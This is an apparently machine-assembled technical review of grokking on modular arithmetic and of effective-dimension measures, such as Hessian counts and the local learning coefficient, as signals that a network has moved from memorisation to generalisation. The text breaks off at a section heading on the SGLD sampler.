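# Effective dimension measures during grokking, and whether they distinguish generalisation from memorisation

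## Grokking, and what it takes to tell a rule from a lookup table

Grokking is generalisation that appears long after a neural network has fitted its training data. The network at first answers every training example correctly but fails on unseen ones, and it starts to get those right only after further training that can be a thousand times as long. Training accuracy is already perfect by then, so it doesn't show the change. Researchers have therefore looked for other measures that do, including counts of the independent directions, or bits, that a trained network uses. Effective dimension is the general name for the counts of directions. Researchers hope that a network that has stored its examples one by one needs many directions and one that has found a rule needs few, so that they can tell which has happened by inspecting the network itself.

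### The task and its two accuracy curves

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported the effect in *Grokking*. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to complete the tables of operations such as addition, division and the composition of permutations from a random part of each table. Every number was a symbol without digits, so the network could learn how the symbols relate only from the table. In their best-known run, on division modulo 97 with half the table as training data, training accuracy came close to perfect within 1,000 steps (updates of the weights). Accuracy on the other half barely moved until step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to catch up. They had switched off weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, to show how late generalisation can begin.

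Most later work uses modular addition. The network receives two numbers $a$ and $b$ between 0 and $p-1$ and must return the remainder of $a+b$ after division by $p$. Experimenters train the network on a fraction of the $p^2$ possible pairs and test it on the rest. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (Manir and Rupa, 2026) used $p=97$ and trained on 1,882 of the 9,409 pairs. The baseline network reached 100% training accuracy at step 1,000 but 99% test accuracy only at step 33,000.

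They describe test accuracy on the plateau in between as near chance, but it was 19.9%, and chance is about 1%. The likely reason is that the network first sums the vectors for $a$ and $b$, so it cannot distinguish 30 + 50 from 50 + 30. A fifth of all pairs are in the training set, so about a fifth of the test pairs appear there in reverse order. A pure lookup table that ignores order would therefore score roughly 20% on this test.

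The grokking onset is the first training step at which test accuracy reaches a set threshold, usually 95%. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026) uses 95% and dates memorisation to the first step at which training accuracy exceeds 99%. Across the 384 configurations in Kataria's sweep, the gap between memorisation and grokking onset ranged from 100 steps to more than 100,000.

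### Two ways to fill in the table

A memorising solution is a setting of the weights that fits the training examples one by one and fails on unseen ones. The amount it must store grows with the number of training pairs. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, points out that there are $p^{p^2}$ ways to fill a $p \times p$ table with numbers below $p$, and that a network cannot generalise on the overwhelming majority of them, since they include every table of random entries, so it can only memorise them. A memorising solution still produces outputs for unseen inputs. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) found that networks that had memorised the same random labels agreed on the training images but differed substantially on other images, depending on the initialisation.

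A generalising solution computes a rule that is valid for unseen examples too, and for modular addition researchers know what the rule looks like. Place each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/p$ and $k$ is a whole number called the frequency. Adding $b$ then means turning by a further $w_k b$, and the wrap-around at $p$ comes for free, because a full turn leads back to the start. The network holds each angle as a cosine and a sine. Writing $\alpha$ for the angle of $a$ and $\beta$ for the angle of $b$, it combines them with the school identities

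$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta,$$
$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\sin\beta + \sin\alpha\,\cos\beta.$$

From these it gives every candidate answer $c$ the score $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which is largest when $c$ is the correct remainder.

A single circle gives some wrong answers almost the same score as the right one. With $p=113$ and frequency $k=14$, a candidate that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. At $k=35$, the same candidate scores −0.990. Adding the scores from several frequencies therefore lets a network clearly separate the right answer from the wrong ones.

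Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found this procedure inside a one-layer transformer they had trained with weight decay on 30% of the pairs for $p=113$. The transformer used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The matrix that turns its hidden units into scores had a rank of about 10, out of a possible 113, with one cosine and one sine direction per frequency. When they deleted all the Fourier components of the scores except those at the five frequencies, the loss (the training penalty for wrong or unconfident answers) fell by 70%. Deleting any one of the five frequencies raised the loss sharply.

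This picture makes effective dimension attractive, but it depends partly on how the network is trained, and a network can generalise without being compact. Nanda and colleagues also trained networks with dropout, which switches off random units during training, in place of weight decay. Several of these passed 99.95% test accuracy while their input and output matrices stayed far from sparse in the Fourier basis. They guess that the networks needed longer training and that dropout forces redundancy.

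### Memorisation, circuit formation, cleanup

Knowing the key frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could go back over training and follow the two solutions separately. They defined two losses.

- Restricted loss is the loss of the network after one deletes everything from its scores except the constant term and the waves $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$ at the key frequencies. It is low once the circular rule works on its own.
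- Excluded loss is the loss on the training data after one deletes only those waves. Memorised answers spread over all frequencies, so the deletion hardly hurts a memorising network and ruins a generalising one.

In the main run, excluded loss and training loss both fell during the first 1,400 epochs as the network memorised the training data (an epoch is one pass through that data, here a single step). From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, training and test loss stayed flat while excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, because the network was forming the circular rule and increasingly using it to answer the training examples. From 9,400 to 14,000, the sum of squared weights and the test loss both fell sharply as weight decay removed what remained of the memorised table. Test accuracy jumped during this last phase, so the rule was largely in place thousands of epochs before the jump.

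Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. At intervals during training, they fitted a new output layer to the network's hidden features, using only the training pairs. In 20 runs at $p=31$, this layer reached 90% accuracy on the unseen pairs more than 3,000 steps before the network's own output layer did.

How early such signals appear depends on the task. In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) adapted restricted loss to the task of deciding whether two numbers are both odd or both even. Restricted loss began to fall only about 50 epochs before test loss did, although the plateau lasted several thousand epochs. Whether grokking requires regularisation, such as weight decay, also varies. Nanda and colleagues' transformers never grokked without some form of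 it, but Gromov's two-layer networks grokked under plain gradient descent with none.

The larger drawback is that researchers can compute both losses only if they already know what mechanism the network learned. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which researchers analyse the mechanism at the end of training and only then evaluate the measure at earlier checkpoints. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) makes the related point that each such measure depends on the algebra of one task. Nobody has a list of key frequencies for a language model, so effective dimension is interesting mainly because researchers can compute it without knowing what the network has learned.

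### Why the number of parameters does not help

The number of parameters is the obvious measure of a network's complexity, but it doesn't change during grokking. The transformer used by Power and colleagues had about 400,000 parameters outside its embeddings, for tables of fewer than 15,000 entries, so it had ample room for either a lookup table or a rule.

*Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) shows how far a network's parameter count can exceed what its task needs. Its network for addition modulo 67 has 24 hidden units and 3,216 parameters. A smaller network, given the numbers already placed on a circle, solved the task perfectly with five units and 20 trained parameters. The larger network used the same algorithm, spread over several frequencies. Gromov wrote down explicit weights that solve the task and found that widening the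 network beyond a certain point adds no new features. Instead, each frequency appears several times with different phases, so the unwanted waves cancel better.

So a useful count has to leave out the slack, and there are four places to take it.

- In the loss landscape (the loss seen as a surface over all possible weight settings), one measures how much room there is to move the weights before the loss rises; the local learning coefficient belongs here.
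- In the weight matrices, one counts the directions along which each matrix acts appreciably, for instance by effective rank.
- In the activations, the vectors a network produces as it processes inputs, one estimates how many coordinates describe the cloud they form.
- In the description length, one counts the bits needed to write the network down with a stated loss of accuracy.

### Four tests

A number that falls while a network groks is easy to find, because a great deal changes over a long training run. To count as evidence that a network has moved from a lookup table to a rule, a measure should meet four conditions:

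1. It differs between a memorising and a generalising network of the same architecture at matched training loss.
2. It changes at the right time.
3. It does not change the same way in negative controls, comparison networks that memorise and never generalise.
4. It needs only training data.

Matched loss is a stricter requirement than matched accuracy. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan note that a network gets a training pair right as soon as the correct answer scores highest by any margin. A network with perfect training accuracy can therefore have any cross-entropy loss (the usual loss, which also penalises low confidence) between zero and $\log p$. Comparing a low-confidence memorising network with a high-confidence generalising one would mix differences in confidence with differences in method. A fair comparison is possible even within one run. Over a window of 7,500 steps in Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's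 experiment, training loss varied by less than 8% while test accuracy rose from zero to above 90%.

The condition doesn't specify which network should score lower. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) reports that on modular arithmetic, the volume of the low-loss region shrank significantly between 500 and 5,000 epochs as test accuracy climbed, while training loss barely changed. This contradicts many researchers' expectation that generalising solutions sit in wide regions of the loss landscape.

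Comparing timing requires runs in which memorisation and the onset of generalisation happen at different steps. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (Mehendale and Chopra, 2026) provides a suitable set of 29 transformers, which all fitted their training data within 250 steps and then grokked anywhere between step 6,500 and step 21,000. A measure that follows memorisation will change at about the same step in all of them, while one that follows generalisation will change with the onset in each run. A change during circuit formation would count as a forecast and a change during cleanup as a confirmation, and either is acceptable. A change that has already begun during memorisation is not enough to show that a measure follows generalisation. *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (2025) found this pattern in a measure of how tightly a network clusters its inputs by class, which dropped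 sharply at generalisation but had begun to fall before it.

There are several kinds of negative control, all imperfect. Shuffling the labels leaves no rule to find but also changes the data. Another option is to use an operation on which the network fails to generalise. Power and colleagues never got theirs to generalise on $x^3+xy^2+y$ modulo 97, even when it trained on 95% of the table. A third is to keep the task and use runs that fail to grok. Of the seven such transformers in Mehendale and Chopra's study, six had weaker weight decay than the runs that grokked, so a measure that only responds to weight decay would separate the groups without detecting generalisation. Runs that appear never to generalise may also just not have done so within the training steps allowed. In Manir and Rupa's study, one run grokked at step 212,000, although three others with the same settings had done so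 by step 34,000.

Measures still fail most often on controls. Mehendale and Chopra tracked how closely each unit's weights resemble a single wave, a natural candidate for an early sign of the circular rule. In the transformers that grokked, this resemblance nearly always rose before generalisation began. But it also rose in all seven transformers that did not grok, and in all five of their simpler networks trained on shuffled labels. Pearce and colleagues likewise show a small network that starts to generalise and then switches to memorising, with periodic embeddings.

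A measure should need only training data, because anyone with labelled examples that the network has not seen can measure test accuracy directly and has little need of a proxy. Restricted and excluded loss both fail this requirement. Splitting the scores into waves requires the network's output on all $p^2$ pairs, and choosing which waves to keep requires the finished network. Nanda and colleagues mention a variant of excluded loss that tries each of the 56 frequencies in turn and keeps the largest value. This variant doesn't need the finished network, but it still assumes that waves are the right thing to look for.

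A measure could pass all four tests and still have no influence on generalisation. Weight decay, for example, might remove the memorised table and lower the dimension as a side effect. The dimension and generalisation would then change together in every run, and neither would change in the controls. To test whether lowering the dimension causes generalisation, one has to force it down from the start of training and check whether generalisation begins earlier.

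## Effective dimension of the loss landscape: curvature counts and the local learning coefficient

Training a network with $d$ weights ends near a low point $w^*$ of its loss landscape. Moving the weights away from $w^*$ raises the loss sharply in some directions and hardly changes it in others. The number of directions that raise the loss is a natural candidate for the network's effective dimension, but it is hard to decide which directions should count as raising it.

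### Counting curved directions

The oldest answer uses the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to every pair of weights. At a minimum, its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in weight space and its eigenvalues $h_i$ are the curvatures along them. A small step of length $s$ along direction $i$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}h_i s^2$. The rank of $H$ is the number of nonzero eigenvalues. The trace is their sum, which measures total sharpness more than dimension. Between the two lies a soft count,

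$$N(H,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{h_i}{h_i+a},$$

where $a>0$ is a threshold that the experimenter chooses. An eigenvalue far above $a$ adds almost 1 to the sum, and an eigenvalue far below $a$ adds almost nothing.

Take a minimum with eigenvalues 100, 1 and 0.01. Its rank is 3 and its trace is 101.01. With $a=1$ the soft count is

$$\frac{100}{101}+\frac{1}{2}+\frac{0.01}{1.01}\approx 0.99+0.50+0.01=1.5.$$

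With $a=0.001$ the same minimum scores 2.9, and with $a=10$ it scores 1.0, so a soft count means little without its threshold.

The formula comes from Bayesian statistics. Suppose each weight has a normal prior with mean zero and variance $1/a$. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood of the data, seeing the data reduces the variance along direction $i$ to $1/(h_i+a)$, which is a fractional reduction of $h_i/(h_i+a)$. In *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), who take the formula from David MacKay's 1992 work, therefore interpret the sum as the number of parameters that the data have determined. They prove that for a linear model with $k$ parameters and $n<k$ examples, the data leave the variance unchanged in $k-n$ directions. The data can therefore determine at most $n$ parameters in this sense.

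They also computed the soft count for image classifiers of increasing width. Among networks wide enough to fit their training data, the wider ones had lower counts and lower test loss, despite having more parameters. This is encouraging, but the networks differ in size and all generalise to some degree, so the result doesn't show that the count would distinguish a network that has memorised its training data from one of the same architecture that has learned a rule.

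One can make similar counts from the Fisher information matrix,

$$F(w)=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_w \log p(y\mid x,w)\;\nabla_w \log p(y\mid x,w)^{\mathsf T}\big],$$

which measures how strongly the network's predictions respond to small changes in the weights. Where the predictions match the true distribution of the data exactly, $F$ equals the Hessian of the expected loss. Elsewhere the two can differ, and $F$ has the practical advantage that its eigenvalues are never negative, whereas those of the Hessian can be when training hasn't reached a minimum.

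*Fisher Width* (2026) divides the trace of this matrix by its largest eigenvalue, which gives $d$ when all $d$ eigenvalues are equal and 1.01 for eigenvalues 100, 1 and 0.01. It needs no threshold, but one very large eigenvalue can keep the result near 1 even when there are many moderate ones. *Effective dimension of machine learning models* (2021) uses a local effective dimension that depends on the number of training examples and rescales $F$ so that its overall size has no effect. *The power of quantum neural networks* (2020) proves that a version computed over the whole weight space converges to the largest rank $F$ has anywhere in that space as the number of examples grows. It also reports that this version rose as the experimenters made the training data more random. A measure of memorisation should rise in this case, though the usual caveat about randomised data applies.

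### Why neural networks are singular

All these counts work best when the loss around a minimum is bowl-shaped. Statisticians call a model regular if no two settings of its parameters give the same predictions and its Fisher matrix has only positive eigenvalues. Otherwise, they call it singular. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) also applies the terms to a single setting of the weights, which is regular if the Fisher matrix there has only positive eigenvalues.

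Neural networks are singular because many settings of the weights compute the same function. The smallest example has two weights, $x$ and $y$, and multiplies its input first by $x$ and then by $y$. Only the product $xy$ affects the output, so the settings $(2,3)$ and $(1,6)$ compute the same function. In networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, doubling any hidden unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones also leaves the function unchanged. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, show that in feedforward ReLU networks the Fisher matrix has a zero eigenvalue at every nontrivial setting of the weights.

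The rank of the Hessian is a good measure of dimension when the loss is constant along the directions with zero eigenvalues and curves upward in the others. Murfet and colleagues call this case minimally singular. The rank becomes unreliable when the loss rises more slowly than a quadratic along some direction, or when two valleys cross. For example, suppose the correct output of the two-weight network is always zero and the average square of the inputs is 1. The mean squared error is then $x^2y^2$, which is zero along both axes. Where the axes cross, every second derivative is zero, so the Hessian has rank 0, even though almost every move away from that point raises the loss.

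### The volume law

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory for models of this kind. In place of curvature it uses volume: how fast the region of nearly optimal weights shrinks as one demands a lower loss. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted his coefficient for a whole weight space to the neighbourhood of a single solution. Let $w^*$ be a local minimum and draw a small ball around it. Write $V(\varepsilon)$ for the volume of the weights in the ball whose loss is less than $L(w^*)+\varepsilon$. As $\varepsilon$ goes to zero,

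$$V(\varepsilon)\approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,(-\log\varepsilon)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient (LLC), the whole number $m\geq 1$ is the multiplicity, and $c$ is a positive constant. The law holds for any analytic loss, meaning one that equals its power series near each point (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025, *Compressibility Measures Complexity*).

When $m=1$, the logarithm disappears and the law can be expressed in bits. Specifying a region that fills a fraction $q$ of the ball takes $-\log_2 q$ bits. Halving the tolerated loss shrinks the region by a factor of $2^{\lambda}$, so each halving takes $\lambda$ more bits. A solution with a low LLC therefore needs little extra precision in the weights to improve its loss.

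In a regular model the region is an ellipsoid. The condition $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i h_i s_i^2<\varepsilon$ gives it a half-width of $\sqrt{2\varepsilon/h_i}$ along direction $i$, and multiplying the $d$ widths together gives a volume proportional to

$$\frac{\varepsilon^{d/2}}{\sqrt{h_1h_2\cdots h_d}}.$$

So $\lambda=d/2$ and $m=1$, and the curvatures affect only the constant $c$. If the loss is a bowl in $r$ directions and exactly flat in the rest, the same calculation gives $\lambda=r/2$, which is why researchers treat $2\lambda$ as a dimension. For networks in general, $2\lambda$ need not be a whole number. Murfet and colleagues admit this "may be disconcerting" but argue that $2\lambda$ is the only geometrically meaningful count of effective parameters.

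The soft count and the LLC can disagree even in a regular model. The minimum with eigenvalues 100, 1 and 0.01 has a soft count of 1.5 but $2\lambda=3$, because the LLC is defined in the limit of zero tolerance, where any positive curvature counts in full. In practice the tolerance is always above zero. Within distance 1 of the minimum, moving along the weakest direction raises the loss by at most 0.005, so at any tolerance above that the direction looks flat.

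### Four small losses

Four losses in one or two variables show where curvature and volume give different measures of dimension. Each loss has its minimum at the origin, and the ball can be replaced by the interval or square with coordinates between −1 and 1, which makes the volumes easy to calculate. The third column gives the share of that interval or square where the loss is below 0.0001.

| Loss | Low-loss share at tolerance $\varepsilon$ | Share at $\varepsilon=0.0001$ | $\lambda$ | $m$ | Hessian eigenvalues at the origin | Soft count, $a=1$ |
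|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x^2$ | $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ | 1% | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 0.67 |
| $x^2+y^2$ | $\tfrac{\pi}{4}\varepsilon$ | 0.008% | 1 | 1 | 2, 2 | 1.33 |
| $x^4$ | $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ | 10% | 1/4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $x^2y^2$ | $\varepsilon^{1/2}\big(1-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\varepsilon\big)$ | 5.6% | 1/2 | 2 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The losses $x^2$ and $x^2+y^2$ are quadratic, and $2\lambda$ equals the number of variables. For $x^4$ and $x^2y^2$, the Hessian at the origin is zero, so the rank, the trace and the soft count are all zero. A curvature count would give these minima the same dimension as a constant loss. But their low-loss regions shrink as the loss threshold approaches zero, and the LLC measures how fast.

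The multiplicity is the number of separate ways to reach the lowest exponent. For $x^2y^2$, the loss is low when either $x$ or $y$ is small. Each way alone would give a volume proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/2}$, and the crossing of the valleys along $x=0$ and $y=0$ adds the logarithmic factor. So $x^2y^2$ has the same $\lambda$ as $x^2$ but more than five times its low-loss share at $\varepsilon=0.0001$.

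The logarithm also makes $\lambda$ hard to estimate at any finite tolerance. Lowering $\varepsilon$ from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-6}$ reduces the share for $x^2y^2$ from 5.6% to 0.79%. Fitting a plain power law to those two numbers gives an exponent of 0.43, but the true value of $\lambda$ is 0.5.

The soft count can change along a valley while the LLC stays the same. The loss $x^2y^2$ is zero at every point $(t,0)$, and the Hessian there has eigenvalues $2t^2$ and 0. As $t$ goes from 1 to 0, the soft count with $a=1$ falls from 0.67 to 0, although the network computes the same function throughout. The LLC is 1/2 at every point, but $m$ rises from 1 to 2 at the origin, where the valleys cross.

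When the loss is a product of even powers, $x^{2k_1}y^{2k_2}$, one can read the answer off directly: $\lambda$ is the smallest of the values $1/(2k_j)$, and $m$ is the number of variables that attain it. The loss $x^2y^4$, for example, has $\lambda=1/4$ at the origin. Other losses need a change of variables first. Setting $x=u$ and $y=uv$ turns $x^2+y^2$ into $u^2(1+v^2)$, in which $u^2$ is the only factor that vanishes. The substitution also multiplies areas by $|u|$. The general rule is

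$$\lambda=\min_j\frac{h_j+1}{2k_j},$$

where $h_j$ is now the power of the $j$-th variable in that area factor and has nothing to do with curvature. Here $h=1$ and $k=1$, so $\lambda=1$, in agreement with the table. A theorem of algebraic geometry that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 guarantees that suitable substitutions always exist. But *Dead Directions* (2026) points out that nobody can practically compute them for typical neural networks, so researchers have to estimate the LLC by sampling weights near the solution.

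The LLC also depends on the size of the ball around $w^*$. At the point $(0,1)$, the loss $x^2y^4$ behaves like $x^2$, so $\lambda$ is 1/2. But any ball large enough to cross the line $y=0$ contains minima with $\lambda=1/4$, and the smaller exponent dominates the volume. The theory therefore assumes that no minimum in the ball is more degenerate than $w^*$.

### Changing the coordinates without changing the function

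A measure of what a network has learned shouldn't change when the weights change but the function stays the same, yet curvature can change a lot. If the correct output of the two-weight network now equals the input, the loss is $(xy-1)^2$. The settings $(1,1)$ and $(10,\,0.1)$ both solve this task perfectly and compute the same function. The Hessian has eigenvalues 4 and 0 at $(1,1)$, and 200.02 and 0 at $(10,\,0.1)$. The trace is about 50 times larger at the second setting, and the soft count with $a=1$ rises from 0.80 to 0.995.

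Dinh et al. (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, turned this into a general objection to the idea that flat minima generalise better. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, multiplying the first layer's weights by $\alpha > 0$ and dividing the second layer's by $\alpha$ leaves every output unchanged. They prove that, starting from any minimum with a nonzero Hessian, this rescaling can make the Hessian's largest eigenvalue and trace arbitrarily large. In deeper networks, it can make many eigenvalues arbitrarily large at once. Any flat solution that generalises can therefore be rescaled into a sharp one that generalises equally well.

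Maddox and colleagues acknowledge that their count is not invariant and compare only models with the same parametrisation. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because $(1,1)$ and $(10,\,0.1)$ are weight settings of the same network with the same parametrisation. A better defence is that training doesn't produce arbitrary scales. Weight decay, for instance, pulls the two-weight network towards $(1,1)$, where the sum of squared weights is lowest.

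For grokking, this defence has both strengths and weaknesses, because weight decay is usually active throughout the run and the size of the weights changes a great deal. In the two-weight example, weight decay lowers the curvature without changing the function. *Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) argues that shrinking the weights should instead raise Hessian measures of sharpness. This can happen because smaller weights give smaller margins, where the cross-entropy loss has more curvature. With two classes, the second derivative of the loss is 0.105 when the correct answer leads by a margin of 2, but only 0.0003 at a margin of 8. A change in the scale of the weights alone may therefore raise or lower a curvature count during grokking.

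The LLC avoids the problem because it is an exponent. A smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse stretches volumes near $w^*$ by a factor between two positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$. If $\tilde V(\varepsilon)$ is the low-loss volume in the new coordinates, then

$$c_1V(\varepsilon)\leq \tilde V(\varepsilon)\leq c_2V(\varepsilon).$$

A smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse can change the constant in the volume law, but not $\lambda$ or $m$. In the example, $\lambda$ is 1/2 at both $(1,1)$ and $(10,\,0.1)$. If the inverse isn't smooth, $\lambda$ can change. Substituting $x=u^3$, whose inverse, the cube root, has no derivative at zero, turns the loss $x^2$ into $u^6$ and lowers $\lambda$ from 1/2 to 1/6.

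The volume itself is not protected in this way. Dinh and colleagues show that, without a ball to limit it, the connected region of low loss around every minimum of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network has infinite volume (provided neither layer is all zeros), because the rescaling can be continued indefinitely. The rank of the Hessian at a minimum is unchanged by smooth changes of coordinates, but, as the table shows, it is zero for both $x^4$ and $x^2y^2$. Computed eigenvalues are also rarely exactly zero, so a numerical rank needs a cut-off, which makes it depend on scale again.

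### Free energy, and which basin a Bayesian learner prefers

The LLC has a further role that curvature counts lack, as the price of a solution in Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner doesn't settle on one setting of the weights. It starts with a prior distribution over all of them and, after $n$ examples, multiplies the probability of each setting $w$ by $e^{-nL(w)}$ and rescales. The share that a basin receives is proportional to the integral

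$$Z=\int_{\text{basin}}e^{-nL(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw,$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the prior. The free energy of the basin is $F=-\log Z$, so the basin with the lowest free energy receives the largest share.

To evaluate $Z$, take the prior as constant across the basin and group the weights by how far their loss exceeds the minimum. The volume with excess loss close to $\varepsilon$ is $dV(\varepsilon)$, and for $m=1$ the volume law gives

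$$Z\;\propto\; e^{-nL(w^*)}\int_0^\infty e^{-n\varepsilon}\,c\lambda\,\varepsilon^{\lambda-1}\,d\varepsilon\;=\;e^{-nL(w^*)}\,c\,\Gamma(\lambda+1)\,n^{-\lambda},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Only weights with an excess loss of around $1/n$ or less contribute much. Taking minus the logarithm leaves

$$F\approx nL(w^*)+\lambda\log n,$$

plus terms that stay bounded as $n$ grows. A multiplicity above 1 subtracts $(m-1)\log\log n$. The loss on a real sample fluctuates around its average, and Watanabe's theory shows that the formula holds despite this.

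In a regular model the penalty is $\tfrac{d}{2}\log n$, as in the Bayesian information criterion, a standard score for choosing between statistical models. Murfet and colleagues remark that by this criterion one should almost never choose a deep network, because $d$ is so large. But the criterion wrongly assumes that a deep network's loss curves upward in every direction around a minimum. Earlier work on flat minima made the same assumption when it added $\tfrac{1}{2}\log\det H$ to the free energy, a term that is minus infinity if any eigenvalue of $H$ is zero.

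Suppose, with invented numbers, that a memorising basin has $\lambda=12$, a generalising basin has $\lambda=10$ and both fit the training data equally well. At $n=1{,}000$, ignoring constants, the formula gives odds of about $n^{2}$, or a million to one, in favour of the generalising basin. If the memorising basin's loss is instead lower by 0.01, its advantage in fit is $0.01n$ and its extra penalty is $2\log n$, which balance at about $n=1{,}460$. The formula favours the generalising basin below that value of $n$ and the memorising basin above it. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) applies this picture to grokking, which it describes as a move from a memorising basin with a higher LLC to a generalising basin with a lower one.

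The theory concerns the average loss over all possible examples, and a memorising solution isn't a minimum of that loss because it fails on unseen pairs. Cullen and colleagues therefore use the loss on the fixed training set, which treats the training pairs as the entire population. The LLC can then be computed from training data alone, but its link to generalisation is weaker. Murfet and colleagues cite Watanabe's result that the expected error of a Bayesian learner is about $\lambda/n$ when it averages its predictions over the posterior (its updated distribution over the weights) and the model can represent the truth. If the training pairs are the whole population, that is an error on the training pairs, so whether a low LLC goes with accuracy on unseen pairs has to be tested experimentally.

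The formula also drops the constant $c$ because $\lambda\log n$ eventually outgrows it, but this may not have happened at the size of a real training set. Suppose one basin has low-loss volume $\varepsilon$ at tolerance $\varepsilon$, and another has $0.001\,\varepsilon^{1/2}$. The second has half the LLC, but it receives the larger share of probability only once $n$ exceeds about 1.3 million, and experiments on modular addition use a few thousand training pairs. The same arithmetic shows that a generalising solution could have both a lower LLC and a smaller low-loss region at measurable tolerances. The shrinking volume reported in the 2025 paper *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* therefore doesn't by itself contradict the account of Cullen and colleagues. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes estimating the local volume directly instead of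 its exponent. That estimate includes the constant but is no longer invariant.

Ordinary training is also not Bayesian sampling, although *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) argues that the long-run behaviour of training resembles a Bayesian posterior adjusted for which regions training can reach.

Even for a true Bayesian learner, a low LLC means only that a solution is easy for that particular model to express. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has a single weight $w$ between 0 and 1,

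$$f(x,w)=w^8f_1(x)+(1-w^8)f_2(x),$$

where $f_1$ is a simple rule, such as copying the input, and $f_2$ is a random lookup table. If the data follow the rule, the minimum is at $w=1$, the loss there is an ordinary bowl and $\lambda=1/2$. If the data follow the lookup table, the minimum is at $w=0$, the squared error grows only as $w^{16}$ and $\lambda=1/16$. The lookup table has the lower LLC by a factor of eight. Lau and colleagues consider the example contrived, because the weights of a real network specify the computation itself and don't merely blend two ready-made functions. They suspect that for neural networks the LLC may track simplicity in a less model-dependent sense, but they leave this as an open question.

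## Estimating the local learning coefficient, and how far the estimates can be trusted

One estimates the LLC by perturbing the trained weights at random and measuring how much the loss rises. Lau and colleagues developed a version of this procedure that works on large networks. The estimate depends on the procedure's settings as well as the network, so it takes some care to interpret.

### From the volume law to a formula

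Suppose one samples weights near $w^*$ with probability proportional to $e^{-n\beta L(w)}$. The number $\beta>0$ is the inverse temperature, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the samples closer to the minimum. By the volume law with $m=1$, the excess loss $\varepsilon$ of a sample has a density proportional to $\varepsilon^{\lambda-1}e^{-n\beta\varepsilon}$. The mean of this distribution is $\lambda/(n\beta)$, so multiplying the average excess loss by $n\beta$ gives an estimate of $\lambda$:

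$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\,\big(\text{mean sampled loss}-L(w^*)\big).$$

The usual choice, $\beta=1/\log n$, comes from a 2013 result by Watanabe. This choice makes the mean of $nL(w)$ equal to $nL(w^*)+\lambda\log n$, which is the free energy formula. Watanabe proved that the estimate is then correct on average as $n$ grows, provided the sampling is exact and stays within a bounded region.

A multiplicity $m$ above 1 biases the estimate downwards, by about $(m-1)/\log(n\beta)$ according to Cullen and colleagues. For $x^2y^2$, where $\lambda=1/2$ and $m=2$, this would lower the estimate to roughly 0.4 at $n\beta=1{,}000$. They suggest repeating the estimate at several temperatures, plotting it against $1/\log(n\beta)$ and extrapolating to $1/\log(n\beta)=0$.

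### Running the sampler

Lau and colleagues draw the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a noisy gradient method that resembles ordinary training:

1. Take the trained weights $w^*$ and record their loss.
2. Starting from $w^*$, change the weights repeatedly by

$$\Delta w=-\frac{\eta}{2}\Big(n\beta\,\nabla L_{\text{batch}}(w)+\gamma\,(w-w^*)\Big)+\sqrt{\eta}\;\xi,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $L_{\text{batch}}$ is the loss on a small random batch of examples and $\xi$ is fresh standard normal noise.

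3. Discard the early steps, called the burn-in, and average the batch losses over the rest.
4. Subtract the loss at $w^*$ and multiply by $n\beta$.

The noise pushes the weights away from $w^*$, the gradient pushes them back towards low loss, and the term with $\gamma$ pulls them towards $w^*$ itself. Researchers usually run several independent chains with different noise and average the results. The sampler already computes the batch losses to get the gradients, so averaging those losses adds almost no computation.

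Take a network with $n=10{,}000$ training examples. Then $\log n=9.21$, $\beta=0.109$ and $n\beta=1{,}086$. If the loss is 0.100 at $w^*$ and the mean sampled loss is 0.150,

$$\hat\lambda=1{,}086\times(0.150-0.100)\approx 54,$$

which corresponds to an effective dimension of about 109. The factor $n\beta$ multiplies errors too: if the mean loss is wrong by 0.001, the estimate is wrong by 1.1.

### The pull towards the trained weights

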